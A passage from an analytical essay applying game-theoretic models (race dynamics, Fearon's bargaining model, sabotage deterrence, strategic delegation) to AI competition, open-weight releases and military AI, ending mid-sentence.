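In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the risk in most settings. If teams do not know their capabilities, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being careless than if there were two teams. If capabilities are public, the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone would be, which also raises the risk. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the strongest of five is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

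Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe.

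They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's "suicide region", except that here the number of competitors helps determine whether firms are in it.

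The cutoff matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger reverses at the cutoff. With fewer firms than the cutoff, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project can also help, even though it adds a competitor, if it leads private firms to slow down.

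The model also supports a claim that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower development, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because outsiders can see little of how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

Having fewer competitors has a drawback that the probability of disaster does not measure. If the leading laboratories merged, the combined laboratory might be careful and still have such a large advantage that everyone else had to accept its terms. Supporters of open release want to prevent that outcome.

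### What releasing the weights changes

Releasing a model's weights gives rivals a better starting point, which narrows the leader's lead and may bring in new competitors. In the models above, both changes usually make racing more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. But release also raises what the loser gets, so competitors have less reason to race.

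The RAND model can show the second effect. Take the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, in which a cautious country had a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Suppose that the loser can now download a system nearly as good as the winner's, so that second place is worth 70 instead of 20:

| | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 85 each |
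| One accelerates | 66 for the accelerator, 34 for the other | 81 for the accelerator, 69 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 75 each |

Accelerating against a cautious rival now yields 81 rather than 85, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. Accelerating is still the best reply to an accelerating rival, yielding 75 compared with 69 for caution, so a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be cautious too. This is an inference from the model, which RAND did not design to study released weights.

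The result also assumes that release leaves the odds unchanged. If shared technology brings the rivals so close that a cautious country has less than about a 17% chance against an accelerating one, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Release may do other harm, such as helping criminals. If that harm is the same whatever pace the countries choose, it lowers every payoff in the table equally and gives them no extra reason to be cautious.

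Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be used to compare the two effects directly. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If release raises the value of second place from 20 to 70, while first place is still worth 100, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Release then makes the race safer if it shrinks the lead by less than 62.5%, and more dangerous if it shrinks it by more. This too is an inference, and it assumes that enmity comes only from lost benefits. A government that fears what a hostile winner would do may stay just as hostile after it has downloaded the model.

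In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written before open-weight models became prominent, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that publishing algorithms and source code would tighten the race and could take away the leader's option to pause. A developer with rivals close behind may lose its lead if it spends six more months on a control method after the rest of the system is ready, or if it adopts a safety measure that makes the AI much slower. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety techniques, which lets outsiders contribute to the safety work, and about a project's goals, which lets them supervise its plans.

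Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing this was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems would by itself keep each of them in check. Systems built from the same published code could share the same flaw, and rival systems might not act in people's interests.

*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader must have something the laggard cannot get elsewhere, so a developer that publishes everything can no longer trade its discoveries for restraint.

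### Why developers release, and when withholding works

Profit may determine how open a developer is before any of these considerations do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a leading developer that chooses how open to be in each of two periods. If it is going to lose its lead in the second period, it profits most by being as open as possible in the first, which the paper calls the "Harvest strategy". If it is certain to win, greater openness also raises its profit. Holding back is therefore profitable only when openness could change who wins, which is also when the race is most competitive.

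Developers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 loosely fits this pattern. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered the larger Qwen3-Max and the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services, according to Epoch AI's table of models. Meta, which had released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Other motives, such as security or the cost of training, could also explain these choices.

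A government that restricts a model's release can give defenders time to use it before adversaries get it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the value of this head start, which depends on whether adversaries can turn to another model, how many defenders have access and whether those defenders use the system. If an equally good model is already available for download, restricting another delays few attackers.

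### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index, on which a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Such gaps grow between releases, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

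The lag depends on what one measures:

| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the lag it found between open and closed models to estimate that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ahead of other open models in that field. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret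 questions.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that keeps its best system for itself therefore probably has a strategic lead of more than three or four months.

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's table includes Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also released open models, but these are smaller than their closed ones. The firms that release open models are therefore mostly trying to catch up with the leaders, who keep their newest systems closed. Open release raises the value of second place for everyone, including governments that have no laboratory.

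How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the prize. A hospital or tax office loses little by getting a system three months later. But if the winner of a race could disable its rivals' defences within weeks, the loser would gain almost nothing from downloading the system later, and second place would be worth closer to 20 than to 70.

### Does release spread power?

Some commentators argue that open weights act as a check on large technology firms and spread the economic benefits of AI more widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports some support for the first claim. In one marketplace, the use of open models relative to closed ones changes with their prices and capabilities, which suggests that the two compete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and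 agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

An open model can protect people who never use it, because it gives them an alternative if talks with a closed supplier fail. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer of a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it, who bargain over the revenue. Suppose they can earn 100 together and nothing without a deal. If they split the gain from a deal equally, each gets 50. If the specialist could earn 40 with a free model instead, it would get that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 in total. The free model doesn't have to be the best one to have this effect.

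The main reply is that weights are of little use without chips. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power becomes a more important source of advantage, so influence over AI will tend to go to those who already have wealth or government power. A state with fifty times as many suitable chips as its neighbour can run about fifty times as many copies of the same downloaded model. Bostrom makes an exception for cases where computing power is plentiful and only a final idea is missing, because open research then makes it easier for a small group to add that idea and win.

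The evidence on computing power is mixed. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. A follower can approach an earlier frontier with much less computation than the leader probably used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best systems from a year earlier or less. But if the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, a system that is a year behind can handle only tasks between a fourth and a fifth as long.

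Whether chips or weights are the bottleneck also depends on the task. An attacker may need to succeed only once. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Open release gives small groups that ability, and the developer cannot recall or centrally repair downloaded weights. Scientific research, mass surveillance and directing a large drone force benefit more from running many copies, which gives data centre owners an advantage.

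States have begun to use open models for civilian and military work. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The Xi'an researchers' military simulations are a more modest use because they are research, not a deployed weapon. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

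## How military AI changes what a state can demand, and when a rival strikes first

A lead in AI can become a lead in military power, and a stronger army lets a state demand more even if it never fights. Fearon (1995) built the standard model of this bargaining in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why states sometimes go to war instead of reaching a deal. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would be better off if they agreed beforehand to the division that the war would produce.

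### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes all of it. Each side also pays a cost, measured on the same scale. A's expected payoff from war is *p* minus A's cost, and B's is 1 − *p* minus B's cost. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if

*p* − A's cost < A's share < *p* + B's cost

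This is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so as long as fighting has any cost, both sides are better off with some peaceful settlement than with war.

With even chances of winning and costs of 0.1 each, the range of settlements both sides would accept runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Now suppose A automates its forces, which raises *p* to 0.7 and cuts A's cost to 0.05 because machines replace soldiers. The range moves to between 0.65 and 0.8. The worst settlement A would now accept (0.65) gives it more than the best one it could have had before (0.6). If B understands this, it gives up land without fighting.

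| | A's chance of winning | A's cost | B's cost | Bargaining range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A automates | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.725 |
| Both automate | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 |
| A can only do more damage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the two sides settle at the midpoint, most of A's gain comes from its better chance of winning. The lower cost alone would move the midpoint only from 0.5 to 0.525. If both automate, neither gains land, but the range is half as wide as before, which leaves less room for a misjudged offer.

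The model measures the costs of war relative to what the winner gains, so they also reflect how much each side values what it is fighting over. A state that would lose few soldiers can still have a high cost if it has little use for the territory. The model also assumes that states can divide what they are fighting over, and that their leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share. Fearon considers both assumptions mild, since states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues.

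Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. States have reason to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength and resolve, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Military AI could make both problems worse.

### Power, costs, demands and uncertainty

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) uses the bargaining model to examine how AI could change a state's power to win, the cost of fighting, the demands it makes and the uncertainty around all three. Better intelligence, logistics, planning and autonomous weapons might raise *p*. But Lindsay warns against treating military power as simply a product of data, chips and algorithms. The United States had far more advanced forces than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not win decisively in any of those wars. New weapons do sometimes help a state win. In a 2025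 paper for Perry World House, Fearon notes that adopting drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

A stronger army improves a state's terms only if the other side knows about it. But many military uses of AI depend on surprise, and revealing them to make a threat also helps the target prepare. Suppose A's new systems would give it a 70% chance of winning, but B doesn't know about them and thinks the chances are even. A will accept no less than 0.65, B will concede no more than 0.6, and the talks fail. If A explains what its systems can do, B might take countermeasures that cut A's chance to 0.55. Both sides would then accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.65, but even the best of these is no better for A than the 0.65 it expects from a surprise attack.

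Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese had much better intelligence about the balance of forces, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about it. Explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

A lower cost of war can also make war more likely by encouraging a state to demand more. Suppose the chances of winning are even, and A thinks that war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. B will certainly accept a demand for 0.6, but it will fight over a demand for 0.8 if its cost is only 0.1. If war costs A 0.1, both demands give A an expected 0.6. If automation cuts A's cost to 0.05, the larger demand gives A an expected 0.625, so A makes it and runs a 50% risk of war. Lindsay makes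 the general point that governments that want more influence will probably have to accept more risk of war.

Risking few lives can also make a threat less convincing, because a threat partly shows what losses a state is willing to suffer. A state may send robots because they fight best or because its public would not tolerate casualties, and the target cannot tell which. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it were ready to follow its machines with troops, but only 30% of the time if it would give up instead. If B thinks these two cases are equally likely, it puts A's chance of winning at 50% and concedes no more than it did before A automated.

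The target may then try to find out how much pain the other side will bear. Lindsay suggests it might attack civilians instead of fighting robots, and cites research by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh on Pakistan, where militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. That fits Lindsay's suggestion, but the militants might also have attacked civilians simply because they could not reach the drones' operators.

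Mishra and colleagues argue the opposite, that cheap force makes threats more believable. Both claims can be true of different threats. Cheap drones make a threat to destroy a radar station tonight more believable, but not a threat to keep fighting for years, which may at some point require soldiers. Automation also doesn't guarantee a cheap war. Lindsay points out that both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a war of attrition.

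AI also gives states more to fight about. If chips, data and skilled people produce military power, states have a reason to fight for control of them. Lindsay suggests that the chipmaker TSMC may make Taiwan more important to the United States. Such assets are hard to bargain over because a state that hands them over weakens its position in the next negotiation. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A government might refuse to give up a chip factory for the same reason, even if losing the factory would do much less harm than a war.

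Lindsay concludes that AI's effect on national security is indeterminate, because AI pushes the four quantities in different directions and governments will disagree about which matters most. That is a fair reading of the model for AI in general, but a particular system with known effects on *p* and on costs, such as the one in the table, can still change the terms substantially.

### What nuclear weapons change

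Fearon's paper for Perry World House argues that even a large advantage in AI would bring little leverage against a state with secure nuclear weapons. Suppose A would win a conventional war over the territory 90% of the time, but B could respond by destroying cities worth five times as much to A as the territory. A's expected payoff from war is 0.9 − 5, or −4.1, so A would prefer peace even if B conceded nothing. If war would be equally ruinous for B, both sides would prefer any division of the territory to war, and the outcome depends on which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

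North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its rivals, and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet American superiority has not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

To change this, AI would have to let a state either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block any that the enemy launched. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, and could not rehearse the operation. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. A near-perfect missile defence would push rivals towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as smuggled bombs or undersea drones. Russia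 appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

These arguments against the conquest of nuclear states apply much less to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that an early lead in military AI could let a state seize land from a non-nuclear opponent, or marginal territory from a nuclear one. If both sides have the technology, Fearon expects it to favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and fire.

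Nuclear deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In the same Perry World House collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what the technology can do. A government that wrongly fears for its nuclear deterrent may build more weapons, adopt riskier launch procedures or attack its rival's AI projects.

### When a rival's rise makes war rational

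Fearon's second reason for war, that states cannot trust each other to keep a deal, explains why a state might attack a rival that has not yet threatened it. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. A makes the offers, and B accepts or fights. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in the second. A war in the first period settles who holds the territory in both. War costs B *c* whenever it happens.

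If B fights now, it expects

2(1 − *p*₁) − *c*

If B waits, A will demand as much as B can bear in the second period, which is *p*₂ + *c*, and leave B with 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. To keep the peace until then, the most that A can offer is the whole territory in the first period, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most

2 − *p*₂ − *c*

B attacks if war is worth more than this, which simplifies to

*p*₂ > 2*p*₁

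If the war cost is 0.1 and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, B expects 1.3 from attacking now and at most 1.1 from peace. B therefore attacks, even if A offers everything it can today.

B's cost of war, *c*, does not affect whether it attacks as long as A's later demand is less than the whole territory. B loses *c* if it fights, but if it waits, A can take an extra *c* in the second period because B is reluctant to fight. Once A would take the whole territory anyway, a higher cost does deter B, and in this example B stays at peace if war costs it more than 0.4. If A could not dictate terms and the two sides, with equal costs, split the later bargaining range evenly, B would attack only if A's later chance of winning exceeded 0.7.

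Both sides would be better off if A could commit to limiting its later demands. If A agreed to take no more than 0.65 in the second period, B would get 1.35 from peace and would not attack. A would get 0.65, compared with the 0.5 it expects from an early war that costs it 0.1. But once A is strong enough to demand 0.9, nothing forces it to keep that promise. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

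This logic would apply to AI only if AI changed the balance of power a great deal and quickly. Fearon's own version of the game has no last period. B values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before and attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so the whole future is worth ten times a single period, and war costs B as much as the territory is worth in one period. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, B expects 4 from war and at most 3.7 from peace, so it attacks. In the two-period game, a state with an even chance of winning would never attack. The longer the stronger side can exploit its advantage, the smaller the shift that provokes an attack. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance is therefore in a much more dangerous position than one that expects its rival to lead for a year.

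If the same shift takes two periods, from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.6, A can keep the peace by taking only 0.15 of the territory in the first period and 0.2 in the second. It can then take 0.7 in every later period. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

How quickly states can turn AI into usable military force is uncertain. Fearon points out in a 2025 paper that a state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production lines and military exercises, and Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Those delays would give the two sides time to adjust their terms. Cyberweapons are probably an exception because they require no new factories.

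Mueller also questions whether the trailing state would want to attack. China might let American firms do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better than the United States does. In the model, this would mean that China expects *p*₂ to stay close to *p*₁.

A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Sharing an AI model or selling advanced chips to a rival could serve the same purpose, although it would also help the rival in any later war.

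### Sabotage, first strikes and shared catastrophe

A state that would not start a war over AI might still sabotage its rival's laboratories. In the earlier two-period game, with a war cost of 0.1 and A's chance of winning rising from 0.5 to 0.8, B expects 0.9 from war and can get up to 1.1 from peace, so A can offer B enough to prevent war. But suppose B can also attempt a cyberattack, at a cost of 0.05, that has a 60% chance of keeping A at its present strength. Success raises B's second-period payoff from 0.1 to 0.4, so the attempt has an expected gain of 0.18, well above its cost. If A cannot tell who carried out the cyberattack, concessions will not prevent it, because B can accept them and attack anyway.

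Root's models of the United States and China also start from mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

Fearon's analysis of surprise attack suggests why. Unlike a preventive attack, a preemptive strike doesn't require anyone's power to be rising. A large advantage from striking first is enough. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if a settlement gives it at least 0.7, and B will refrain only if A gets no more than 0.5, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, none exists if the difference in a side's chance of winning between striking first and striking second exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

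Repeated play does not help when a state can lose everything to the first blow, because that state cannot punish the attacker later. This may explain why repeated play makes matters worse in Root's models but not in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war by themselves. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but even they did not reason that someone would have to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. First-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and leave less room for mistakes.

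Root's remaining addition, a growing risk of misuse, loss of control or proliferation, makes cooperation possible. Tan is much more pessimistic about shared danger, and explains why by comparing it with nuclear deterrence. Suppose that launching a nuclear first strike reduces a state's payoff by 10 and has an 80% chance of disarming the enemy. If it fails, retaliation reduces the payoff by another 100. A state that waits avoids these losses, so it attacks only if victory is worth more than 37.5. Doubling the loss from retaliation raises that threshold to 62.5.

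In the AI race, the harm from a disaster cancels out of the comparison between going first and coming second, which creates Tan's "suicide region". With the same numbers (an 80% chance that the system is safe and nothing for the loser), going first is better once the prize is worth 12.5, however bad a disaster would be.

Developers have more reason to go first when they believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, going first also prevents a launch it considers more dangerous. In Tan's formula, the smallest prize that makes going first the better choice then falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the harm from a disaster also doubles, that threshold falls to zero. The developers most worried about catastrophe would therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan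 cites public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning.

Tan proposes requiring the first developer to post collateral that it would forfeit for deploying an unsafe system. In this example, counting the harm to both sides, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Collateral of 200, twice the harm a disaster would do to one side, would make the developer wait until the prize was that large. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the harm of global ruin and presents the rule as a guide for smaller disasters. The amount required also depends on when the developer loses it. Tan's formula applies the penalty only if the system proves unsafe, but the accompanying proposal would take the money from anyone who deploys without a safety certificate. Because that loss would be certain, collateral of 40 would have the same effect.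 Under either rule, some authority would have to be able to take money from a superpower.

Two of Tan's assumptions may overstate the size of the suicide region. Tan assumes that the loser of the race ends up with nothing, but if Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser could still resist demands on its vital interests. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because winning would be as valuable as before. But under the formula, an accident that halved the developers' estimate of safety, from 80% to 40%, would double the prize needed to make going first worthwhile, from 12.5 to 25.

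### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If states have reason to sabotage each other's AI projects, the threat of sabotage might keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not seek sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

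The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities as measures that would keep such a standoff stable. The distance would let a rival strike a data centre without killing large numbers of civilians.

Critics have focused on the differences from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. A training run for a commercial model and one meant to produce a decisive weapon may use the same chips in the same building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the related problem that a rival's progress is hard to observe.

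Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90% of those but also wrongly suspect 20% of the rest. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 9 real bids and 18 ordinary projects. A state that acted on every warning would sabotage an ordinary project two times out of three. Its rival would also have less reason for restraint, which would not reliably protect it from sabotage.

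Another difference is that a state threatening sabotage is threatening only to stop a project, so the threat deters only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack because of the terrible harm that would follow, even though retaliating would save nobody. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If its owner is certain that a rival will attack it but expects the attack to fail half the time, the project is still worth 50 − 20 = 30 on average, and the owner goes ahead. The attack would need at least an 80% chance of success to deter the owner. States could therefore sabotage each other's projects often while deterring very few of them.

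Mazarr considers the threat not at all credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which are a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize a rival that crosses it.

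Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts the proposal as policy. The right stabilising measures, they say, could turn these threats into deterrence. The preventive-attack model supports the first part of this reply, since a state facing a large, rapid loss of power has reason to act. The reply is weaker on whether sabotage would work, because a state may be willing to carry out its threat but unable to stop the project.

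The stabilising measures also conflict with other ways of staying safe. Mueller notes that a government can discourage attacks on its facilities by placing them near civilians, which makes escalation more likely if a rival strikes. The Center for AI Safety recommends placing them away from civilians. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, but deterrence by sabotage requires it to stay vulnerable. Mueller adds that keeping it vulnerable would be difficult because private firms own most of it and it has many duplicate parts.

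Transparency can also increase the danger late in a race. Tan finds that reliable monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from the goal, because each can see that the other is not about to win. Near the end, the side that is behind can see that it is about to lose. It may then rush out an unsafe system, or it could attack if it has the means of sabotage. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

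States could also try to deter the sabotage itself. Mueller groups the options into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and offering the rival something better than an attack. Protection is expensive because an attacker can pick whichever laboratory, power line or employee is least well guarded. If an attack is cheap enough, even a small chance of success may justify it. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which is easy after a missile strike and difficult after a subtle corruption of training data. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might gladly accept a loss if the leader loses more. In a footnote citing Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess.

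The remaining option is reassurance, which is hard between governments that distrust each other. Mueller recommends dialogue between the United States and China, and advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. Washington has limited control over that message because AI companies shape expectations of AI more than the government does, and bold predictions help them raise money.

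## Handing a decision to a machine to make a threat believable

A threat of sabotage or war achieves little if the target expects the leader to back down. The leader can sometimes avoid this problem by handing the decision to someone who cannot back down. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this with the sale of a house.

The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, and so has little reason to believe a refusal to go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale, which illustrates Schelling's point that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength".

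An agent may also help because it has its own motives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. A machine's owner could use it in either way, by giving it fixed orders or by building it to pursue a goal the owner does not share. An ordinary program also lacks the fear or second thoughts that might stop a human agent at the last moment.

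The other side can sometimes get such a commitment cancelled. In another version of Schelling's example, the buyer has a bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A machine has a similar weakness if an engineer can switch it off, because the target of the threat can pressure the engineer's employer.

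### Two sellers and an aggressive agent

Economists call this strategic delegation, which means gaining an advantage by letting an agent with different aims or rules decide in one's place. In the 1980s John Vickers modelled firms that reward managers for sales volume as well as profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied managers whose pay depends partly on sales revenue.

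Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to put on the market, and

price = 12 − A's quantity − B's quantity

A firm maximises its profit by subtracting its rival's quantity from 12 and selling half of what remains. If both firms do this, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

Now A hands its decision to an agent that maximises profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, so the agent acts as if the price were 3 higher. (A reward for revenue would change nothing here, because with no costs revenue equals profit.) B knows about the bonus and cuts back. A sells 6 units and B sells 3, at a price of 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. If the agent is a program, the bonus costs A nothing because it is only a number in the program's instructions.

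B can hire an aggressive agent too. If each firm chooses the best bonus given the other's, both set it at 2.4 and earn 11.52. A firm that then dismissed its agent would earn only 10.24, so both firms hire aggressive agents, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only A has an aggressive agent | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
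| Both have aggressive agents | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Both have machines fixed at 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what happens if the firms use rigid machines instead. A machine that sells 6 whatever B does would also earn A 18 if B adjusted to it. But if both firms use such machines, they sell so much that neither firm earns anything. An agent with an aggressive goal still responds to its rival, so the firms lose less when both use one. Fershtman and Judd add that owners want agents who can adjust to demand, because owners seldom know in advance how strong it will be.

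A player can also defend itself by fixing its own choice in advance. If B visibly fixes its output at 4, A's best output is also 4, and an aggressive agent would only reduce A's profit. A government might bind itself in advance to refuse certain demands, so that a rival gains nothing by automating its threats.

These effects matter most when competitors are few. Fershtman and Judd find that as the number of firms grows, owners go back to telling their managers to maximise profit. Strategic delegation is therefore more relevant to a rivalry between two great powers than to a market with hundreds of small firms.

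### What the rival must know

In the two-seller example, A gains only because B cuts its output from 4 to 3, and B does so only if it knows about A's agent. If A secretly orders a machine to sell 6, B still sells 4, the price falls to 2, and A earns 12 instead of the 16 it would have earned without the machine. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments when owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing the agent. The paper also examines cases where these conditions fail.

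The agent must also be hard to replace. Once B has cut back to 3, A would do better to replace its agent and sell 4.5, earning 20.25 instead of 18. If B expects this, it has no reason to cut back as far as 3. Software is a poor commitment device in this respect because its owner can usually change it in minutes. The owner would have to show that it had given up that power.

Aggression does not always pay, even when the rival can see it. Fershtman and Judd find the opposite effect when firms with somewhat different products choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose each firm sells

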